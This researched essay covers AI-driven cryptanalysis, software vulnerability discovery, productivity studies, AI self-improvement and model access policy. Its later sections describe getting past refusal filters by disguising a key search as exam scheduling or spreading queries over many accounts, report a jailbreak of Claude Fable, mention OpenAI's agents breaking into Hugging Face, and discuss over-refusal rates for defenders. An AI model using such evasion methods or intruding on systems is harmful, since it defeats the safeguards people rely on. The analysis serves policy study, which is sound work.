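Fluri and colleagues gave AI models 191 code-breaking tasks, most based on unsuccessful entries in contests run by NIST, the American standards institute. A model gets the source code and writes an attack program, which a checker runs against a new secret. Code-breaking suits a formal solver well because running an attack shows whether it works.

The five models tested each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes that already had known practical attacks. Of the 142 schemes without one, each model broke between 6 and 12 at full strength, and between 24 and 61 when weakened versions were included. The larger figures probably overstate the models' ability, because one of the models, Claude Opus 4.8, helped design many of the weakened versions, and weakening a scheme sometimes accidentally introduced new flaws. Some of the attacks were new. Two models independently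 found how to recover the whole 128-bit key of a scheme called SpoC, and one exposed an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI. None of the models broke full-strength AES.

Finding an error in how a cryptographic scheme uses a hard mathematical problem seems easier than solving the problem. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions. Every failure was in how the construction used its mathematical assumption rather than in the assumption itself. One of the eight was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, and the person who sealed it could open it to show any message.

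In July, Anthropic's researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, and a faster attack on seven-round AES, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find a symmetry that experts had missed in more than two years of studying HAWK. The attack recovered a key for a small test version of HAWK in under four hours on one server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*.

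The AES attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. Even an 800-fold speedup only reduces 2⁹⁹ steps to about 2⁸⁹, and the attacker would still need an impractical number of encrypted messages. Neither result affected a system in use.

In November, Anthropic published four papers on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two NIST standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on lattice problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. Quantum computers could break RSA, an older encryption method, if anyone built a large enough one. One of the papers describes a quantum attack on lattice problems for which the computation required grows much more slowly with key size than it does for earlier attacks.

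An attack whose number of steps grows more slowly isn't necessarily faster at the sizes people use. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes 2 to the power of (log₂ n)³. When n is 256, the new attack takes 2⁵¹² steps and the old one only 2²⁵⁶. When n is 4,096, the new attack takes 2¹⁷²⁸ steps and the old one 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

The real standards fall on the side of such a crossover that is unfavourable to the attacker. A panel of independent cryptographers called the scale of the attack "galactic" in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, according to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that a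 quantum computer able to run it would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

The attack exploits extra structure that makes these lattices efficient, and the panel expects someone to improve the attack. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces the company's statement that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Lean had checked the proofs, but Martin notes that only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers, so a mistranslation could have gone unnoticed.

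Those published results are important for research but of little use to anyone who wants to read other people's messages. A later announcement may matter more. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, that NIST's post-quantum standards aren't affected and that the public faces no immediate threat.

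Outside researchers will need the details before they can judge how serious the weaknesses are. The companies consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. They had planned to replace their own systems' cryptography several years from now but moved the date up to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously.

### Finding flaws and proving there are none

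An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says attackers very rarely target the cryptography itself and instead go after the implementation, the code that carries out the mathematics. In a typical error, a program copies a name into a space for 64 characters without checking the name's length. A longer name overwrites whatever the computer has stored next to that space, and a carefully chosen one can make the computer run the attacker's instructions.

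A solver that relies on a problem's structure is much better suited to finding software flaws than to finding cryptographic keys. A monitoring program can detect a memory overwrite as it happens, so the solver's attempts can be scored reliably. The solver can also detect partial progress, since an input that reaches a new part of the program brings it closer to any errors there. And programmers repeat one another's mistakes, so experience with old flaws helps to find new ones.

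AI models have become good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview could do this in almost every piece of software its researchers tried, including several major cryptographic libraries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in April 2026 that the same model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected companies.

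One bad input proves that a program has a flaw, but proving by testing that it has none requires trying every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, as many as AES-128 has keys. If no input causes an overwrite, a perfect solver could prove it, so the same solver that broke cryptography would also greatly help secure software. If a structure-dependent solver finds no such input, one may still exist, as in the search for inputs that make a robot's policy misbehave.

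The alternative is to prove that a program behaves as specified on every input. In 2009, an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The core had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines. The work took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools, or roughly half a working day per line of C. The proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some hand-written machine-level code were correct.

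Verified software has done well in tests. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. They found errors in every compiler they tried, but none in the verified part of one called CompCert. Mozilla's Firefox browser uses verified code for some of its cryptography, where a small programming mistake can expose everything the cipher protects.

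With AI, such proofs seem to take much less human work. OpenAI's model wrote and checked the Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof in less than a day, a job that would probably have taken people years. In early 2026, Lean's developers reported that Claude, with little human guidance, had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

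A tester then ran the Lean version on many malformed files. The verified code had no memory errors, but the tester found one in the software that runs Lean programs, and another fault in a part of the library that nobody had verified. A compression library is also unusually simple to specify. To prove that a hospital's record system is secure, someone would first have to write down who may see which record in every circumstance, and that doesn't get easier when the proof takes less work.

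### Chemical and biological weapons

A computer can't confirm that a substance would work as a weapon the way it can confirm that a key opens a file, but parts of the design problem are formal. A program can predict how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein or how toxic it is likely to be, and a solver can search for molecules with high scores. In 2022, researchers at a drug-design company reported that they had reversed the toxicity penalty in their software. In under six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules.

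Those ratings were predictions and could prove wrong in the laboratory, as predictions about protein binders sometimes do. Even a perfect solver would provide only information, so an attacker would still need restricted materials, equipment, and the practical skill to make a substance without being caught or injured.

Language models might supply some of the missing skill, and Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2026. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet and language models, and the other only the internet. Four people in the first group (5.2%) and five in the second (6.6%) completed the whole sequence.

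The trial had so few successes that it could have missed a real difference. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and a combined analysis estimated that it was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference or may have helped considerably. Language models have also improved since the trial. A formal solver would probably be less useful to a novice than the models in the trial, because it can't suggest why an experiment failed.

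### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In cryptography, a perfect solver would give attackers almost all the advantage. With real solvers, the effect depends partly on whether a code is already in use. HAWK was only a candidate when its weakness was found, so the discovery did defenders very little harm. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break codes, because nothing else would make cryptography more trustworthy.

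Codes already in use take years to replace. The US government's June 2026 plan, as described in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, gives agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to change those systems' signatures. The deadline for most other systems is 2035. Replacing a code also doesn't protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded and could decrypt after a later breakthrough.

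CIRG recommends *hybrids*, which combine two codes based on different mathematics so an attacker has to break both. If each code had a 5% chance of failing within a decade and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing in that time would be 0.25%. A solver that was good at mathematics in general would make the failures less independent, but hybrids would still be safer than either code alone.

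Someone who discovers a weakness has to decide whom to tell. In *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, a LessWrong thread about owning a fast solver for NP problems, one participant would have kept very quiet about it. Another preferred to release it, since secret code-breaking works only while people don't suspect it, and the solver would also do a lot of ordinary good. The first replied that if it had to be released, the owner should demonstrate it anonymously to banks and give everyone a year or two to prepare. The December announcement followed a similar plan on a smaller scale, but judging by the government's deadlines, two years would probably be too short.

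In software, wide access probably favours defenders who maintain their products. They have the source code and can run the solver before release, so they can fix most of the flaws that an attacker with the same solver would find. Some AI developers also limit advanced cyber features to vetted users, which gives defenders a head start. Defenders lose this advantage with old routers or medical devices that nobody updates. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that an update fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. AI makes that comparison faster, so owners have less time to install each update.

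A solver helps defenders least in biology. Better design tools may help them find a vaccine sooner, but they still have to test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it, while an attacker does not have to show that a weapon is safe. For now, getting materials and laboratory skill is a bigger obstacle for attackers than finding a design. If laboratories that make substances to order became cheap and accepted any customer, the same solver would be much more dangerous.

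## Work, research and the distribution of power

Even if a solver designs a vaccine quickly, people still have to test it, and many other projects are like this to some degree. Someone has to choose a problem worth solving, state it exactly, solve it, check the answer, try it in the world, and often get permission to use it. If solving becomes quick and easy, the other steps take up most of the time, and the people who are good at those steps, or who own what the steps require, become more valuable.

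### What a free solver saves

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 of which are spent solving a formal problem. If a solver does that step instantly, the project takes 70 days, so it runs about 1.43 times as fast. This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering that the steps that aren't sped up limit the gain from speeding up the others. A solver ten times as fast as people would cut the project to 73 days, only three days longer than with an instant solver.

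Suppose a hypothetical project takes 100 days: 10 to choose the problem, 15 to state it, 30 to solve it, 15 to check the answer, 20 for experiments and 10 waiting for permission. The gain from a solver is larger if it also helps with other steps, and smaller if its answers are hard to check.

| Effect of the solver | Days left | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Solving is free | 70 | 1.43 times |
| Solving is free, but checking takes twice as long | 85 | 1.18 times |
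| Solving is free, and stating and checking take half as long | 55 | 1.82 times |
| The same, and experiments take half as long | 45 | 2.22 times |
| Only choosing and permission still take time | 20 | 5 times |

Checking could plausibly take twice as long, given that mathematicians struggled to read some of OpenAI's October manuscripts. Experiments might take less time, because a solver that picks better candidates leaves fewer to test, as in protein design.

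The solver also increases the number of projects a team can complete. Waiting for permission takes time but little work, so a team that runs several projects at once needs 90 days of work for each one without the solver and 60 with it. It therefore completes 1.5 times as many. The 30% share also describes projects that people already consider worth starting. If a project needs 10,000 days of solving and 70 days of everything else, nobody will attempt it without a solver, and a solver that cuts the solving time to almost nothing makes it 144 times as fast. Breaking a cipher and proving an old conjecture are closer to this case than to the 100-day project.

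### Programming as a test

Programming is a good test of the bottleneck argument because a computer can run code and check much of what it does. AI coding tools accept ordinary language, so they aren't pure formal solvers, but writing code now takes very little effort with them.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting each of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

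| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions of a program) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how well more of one input can make up for less of the other, with zero meaning not at all. If the two inputs count equally and human effort stays fixed, doubling the AI's output raises the final output by 21%, and unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law would allow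 the final output to double if half the work took no time, because it assumes people can move from that step to the remaining ones.

Users are another bottleneck. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores but has changed little on a fourth site, SourceForge. Total use of new applications in the first three months after launch did not rise on any of the four. The new programs may be worse, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The study also covers little of the software that companies write for their own use, and developers chose when to adopt AI, so the matching may not have removed every difference between the groups.

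*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the review stage at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. The study uses the firm's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months.

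The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase came from changes that affected everyone, and the main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46. Developers gained about 12% when they first adopted AI and more as they used it. On average, adoption raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the gain in older ones was too small to distinguish from chance.

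The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The firm coped mainly by having software do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that the firm later reversed. This is some evidence that quality didn't collapse, but the measure would miss faults that appear only after a year, or code that nobody can maintain. The firm also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Different statistical methods put the average gain from adoption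 between 14% and 42%.

Randomised evidence is now hard to get. A METR trial in the first half of 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR then ran a second experiment with newer tools but considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI (METR, 2026).

Human review of code also seems to be declining at organisations that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. The difference disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific users rather than from how reviewers treat AI-written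 code. But reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, including changes that people wrote themselves.

### The case that cheap solvers spread power

If expert problem-solving becomes cheap, people who lack access to experts gain the most. Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains among less active developers. In the firm that He and colleagues studied, managers gained the most, about 86%, and many of them had previously written little code.

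Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the Python programming language. They applied it to more than 30 million code contributions by 160,000 developers. According to the final figures in *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI writes about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and the country's lead over others is modest and shrinking. Programmers who use AI seem more willing to work on kinds of software that are new to them. The total effect on output was small, at 3.6%, but the researchers warn that uneven use could widen gaps in skill and income.

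Competition between AI developers also helps, because no single company then controls access to a good solver. Stanford HAI's yearly AI report (2026) shows that the leading developers were close in March 2026. When people voted on pairs of anonymous answers, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 and the best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had 1,424. By the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. But people mostly vote on answers to everyday requests. Only GPT-6 Astra settled any of the Erdős problems in the official attempts, so having the best solver may matter much more on hard problems than the ratings suggest.

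The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The lower figure is a hundredfold gain, which by Amdahl's law would require AI to remove at least 99% of the human work from each project, including most of the choosing, checking and negotiating. None of the programming studies found a reduction close to that size.

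### The case that they concentrate it

A solver's answers are worth more to people who have the means to act on them. Suppose a university group has one designer who produces ten protein designs a year, and a company has 100 such designers. The group's laboratory can test 50 designs a year and the company's can test 20,000. Without a solver, each can test every design it produces, so the group tests 10 a year and the company tests 1,000. If a solver supplies as many designs as each can test, the group tests 50 and the company tests 20,000. Both are better off, but the company now tests 400 times as many designs as the group, up from 100 times.

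The company's lead can instead shrink if testing is easy to buy. If the group can send 500 designs a year to a commercial laboratory, the lead falls to 40 to 1. A cheap solver therefore narrows the gap between two groups when the resource that remains scarce is more evenly distributed than problem-solving skill was, and widens it when that resource is less evenly distributed.

Computing power is one of several scarce resources that are very unevenly distributed. Few universities could afford to run thousands of copies of a model at once, as OpenAI did on the Millennium problems. Even ordinary use has become expensive. At the firm with the doubling target, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while tool spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. A software company in a rich country can easily afford $856 a month per developer,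 but many programmers elsewhere earn less than that.

AI use is already higher in richer countries. In September 2025, Anthropic compared countries' use of Claude with the size of their working-age populations. Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as expected for its population, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times, so use per working-age person was about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India. These figures cover one company's product, and people in poorer countries may prefer cheaper or free models. The figures also don't measure who benefits from AI.

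Private data gives its owners a similar advantage. Anyone can ask a solver for the program that best predicts which customers will repay a loan, but a bank with 20 years of repayment records will get a much better one than a newcomer. Established companies also have an advantage in reaching customers. Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of new applications fail to reach even a modest audience. If writing an application costs almost nothing, an established company can copy a good idea within days and offer it to its millions of users, while the inventor still has to find users.

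The need for permission can hold back the powerful too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Residents can still oppose a data centre even if a solver has improved its design.

The evidence that AI spreads skills is fairly good, at least in programming. The evidence on power is less direct, since no study here measures who gets the profits or influence. But the example of the two laboratories suggests that wider access to skills won't be enough to spread power when testing, data and customers belong to a few organisations.

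### Using solvers to improve AI

A company that uses a solver to build a better solver could pull ahead of everyone else. Some parts of AI research are formal problems. A program can time a piece of training code, as in AlphaEvolve's work for Google, or measure how accurately a small model predicts text. Other parts are hard to score. Finding out whether an idea works in a very large model may require training one, and nobody has a reliable way to score a model's safety.

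In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while Claude completes most of the task. Anthropic placed 26% of its work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

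Anthropic calculated these figures itself from internal messages and documents. According to Business Today, the company cautions that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. A share of tasks also doesn't measure a gain in speed. If Claude had cut the time needed for exactly 26% of the work to zero and changed nothing else, research would run 1.35 times as fast.

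Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). One reason may be the same bottleneck that the programming studies found. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits the company's pace, which Anthropic calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

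The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart in the company's September report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. Over 20 working days, that is $12,000 a month, or 14 times what the software firm spent per developer on its main tool. The chart shows that OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on AI, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make discoveries.

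### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Better AI helps researchers to improve AI, but progress could still slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the feedback would be strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no more researchers or computers. They multiply three quantities:

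1. how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable;
2. how much more efficient training becomes when more research gets done;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when training is more efficient.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition and compares it to the reproduction number of a disease, which spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. Progress can be rapid even when the product is below 1 if companies keep buying more computers. The product can also rise above 1 before anyone notices progress accelerating.

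Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, training efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more research effort raises efficiency by 1%. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The feedback between capability and research therefore sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, because this raises efficiency by at least 15%, which adds about one more point.

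They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive after its models had gained 16 points, and a 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, multiplies productivity by about four. At 9%, the first extra point leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to about 0.35 more, and so on, until the total levels off at less than 2.5 points.

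This estimate is very rough. The researchers think the engineers' figure is probably much too high. If Claude had only doubled productivity, the gain per point would be about 4%. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, also questions how well people can answer such surveys. It adds that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

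The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that training becomes ten times as efficient each year when every stage is included. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. But research effort has probably grown faster recently, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

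In a METR note (2026), two of the economists call the calculation a loose first draft and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They think the feedback is getting stronger, and it would strengthen further if AI became good at choosing what to work on. In an Anthropic comparison they cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

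A solver that works only on scored problems might cause just a short spurt of progress. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive parts, and a program can score improvements to only one. Even if a solver makes that part free, the cost of training only halves, and progress stalls until someone improves the other part. The scored part may also have a natural limit. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, a solver can at most double that.

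Researchers may also run short of computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether more research labour can make up for such a shortage. Both authors later joined the team behind the feedback model, whose paper calls their results inconclusive. If labour can't make up for computing power, even a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

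Even if the feedback sustains itself, it may at first improve AI mainly at tasks a program can score, such as mathematics and coding. In that case, Cunningham and colleagues expect breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but little change in messier fields. They also warn that a small technical lead could grow into a large difference in power between companies or countries.

Human attention is already scarce at the companies that would have to notice a problem. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out. Another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

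## Deciding who gets access

The companies that run these agents also decide who else can use the models behind them. Their decision holds only until somebody releases a model that is about as good without the same restrictions.

### How long a restriction lasts

The best guide is how far open-weight models trail closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several measurements of this lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, covers only hacking skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives another estimate. The usual method is to find the earliest closed model that scored as well as a given open one and count the months between their releases.

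| Published | Source | Skills tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General, one model | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking. The October figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap is widening again.

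OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September 2026 but restricted its strongest hacking features. If the October figure holds, an open-weight model would match those features in March or April 2027. A defender who gets access to them in early December would have only three or four months to use them before attackers have something similar.

The restriction could last longer than that. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was still significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, and some of their developers have begun to restrict them. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back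 cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking skills of their latest models before release, and that Alibaba didn't publish the weights of its newest Qwen model.

Once a skill is available, its price can fall quickly. AISI compared pairs of models by their cost on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. The drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2, released four months later, was much smaller, from $15.17 to $6.12. These figures use advertised prices, and real costs may differ. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

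### Should everyone have a solver?

In the thread under *Asking Precise Questions*, one participant wrote that even a magical optimiser wouldn't currently help save the world but could easily help destroy it. The participant accepted the optimist's examples, such as protein folding, but added that their real disagreement might be over how much a distant end of the world matters compared with immediate benefits.

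Part of the dispute, though, is about the number of users. Benefits add up across all users, but a single user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. The chance that at least one of them does so is 0.1% with a thousand users and 63% with a million. A thousand times as many ordinary benefits may not outweigh the added risk.

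The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a similar worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make from common materials. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless countries get much better at policing individuals and coordinating with each other. He thinks nobody can be confident that this hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it's true.

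A solver that everyone could use would speed up invention and let people search deliberately for technologies that would destroy civilisation. Such a search could succeed only if some precisely stated problem had an answer that a small group could carry out with materials it could get. Nobody knows of such a problem. A perfect solver would break most encryption, which would do enormous damage but probably wouldn't end civilisation.

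Bostrom considers near-total surveillance and much stronger global government as protection. As he acknowledges, a tyrant could use either, so the protection might be as bad as the danger. Restricting access to a solver is far milder, but it has some of the same fault, because the few people who keep access gain power over everyone else.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made perhaps the most careful case for openness in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that published weights let more people decide how AI should behave, help researchers, allow outside scrutiny, and weaken monopolies. They weigh these benefits against only the *marginal risk*, the harm people could do beyond what closed models and existing tools such as search engines already allow. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including hacking and biological weapons,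 and found it too weak to establish the marginal risk.

Some newer evidence does bear on marginal risk. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The security firm CrowdStrike found that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. The Firefox test is the better evidence because it measures what the model can do and what it costs, while the hackers might have managed the same attacks with other tools.

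Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that studies how AI companies manage risk, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

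### Release to everyone

A developer can release a solver to everyone by running it as a public service or by publishing its weights. If something goes wrong with a public service, the developer can read its logs, ban a user, add a safeguard or shut the service down. A developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options, as AISI points out, because users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies that nobody monitors.

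When a model is released openly, no company can change or withdraw users' copies, and hospitals or law firms can run it without sending their data to anyone. Open release also keeps a few companies from choosing who benefits. But if the release was a mistake, the first sign may be a series of attacks that investigators can't trace to a particular user.

A cautious developer can reduce the risk by waiting to release a model until similar ones are widely available, since one more then adds little danger. It can also use the model to find flaws and warn the affected organisations before release. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 before publishing the model's weights in August, according to Ding and Anderson. The model could still produce the Firefox attacks two months later, because each new security fix reveals another flaw for it to exploit.

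### Refusing some kinds of question

Another choice is to give everyone access but refuse dangerous questions. This would keep most of the benefits if the developer could tell which questions were dangerous. That is very hard with a formal problem, which consists of a scoring program and doesn't include the user's reason for wanting the answer. A request to factor a 2,048-bit number could come from a mathematician or from a thief with a bank's public key.

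The developer could refuse all factoring problems, but a user can submit the same problem in another form. A computer can quickly translate any NP question, by way of SAT, into a question about scheduling exams so that no student has two at once. Someone who wants an AES key could therefore submit a huge exam-scheduling problem and work out the key from the time slots in the answer. The user could also spread the 128 yes-or-no questions needed for the key across 128 accounts.

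No filter can recognise every harmful problem disguised as a harmless one, because no program can determine in all cases whether two programs compute the same thing. Limiting the programs' size and running time makes the comparison possible in principle, but it may still be as hard as the problems people want solved. Checking the answer doesn't help much either, because the answer to a problem disguised as timetabling looks like an ordinary timetable.

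Disguising a problem works best when the solver is perfect, because a perfect solver doesn't need familiar patterns. A solver that relies on such patterns would probably do much worse on the timetable than on the original problem, because the translation hides them. Language models also tend to work better when the user explains the task, and a filter can check that explanation. Refusals may therefore work tolerably well for today's systems, even though they would be almost useless for the box in the thought experiment.

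The purpose of a request is often unclear even when it is written in ordinary language. A researcher who finds a flaw in software may write a program that exploits it, to convince the maintainers that the flaw is real, and a criminal could use the same program to break in. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from leading models. Since most users are honest, even an accurate filter stops mostly honest requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly stopping 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it will stop 90 malicious ones and about 10,000 honest ones.

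Refusals fail when someone finds a *jailbreak*, a way of asking that gets around them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most advanced model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, writes that a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, found a jailbreak that seemed to give users Mythos-level abilities. In June 2026, the US government responded by barring foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using either model, and the company switched both models off for all its customers.

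Anthropic said the jailbreaks were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. If so, banning Fable did little to keep such abilities from attackers, and the refusals that other companies relied on were also weak. The government lifted the ban on 30 June.

### Access for vetted users

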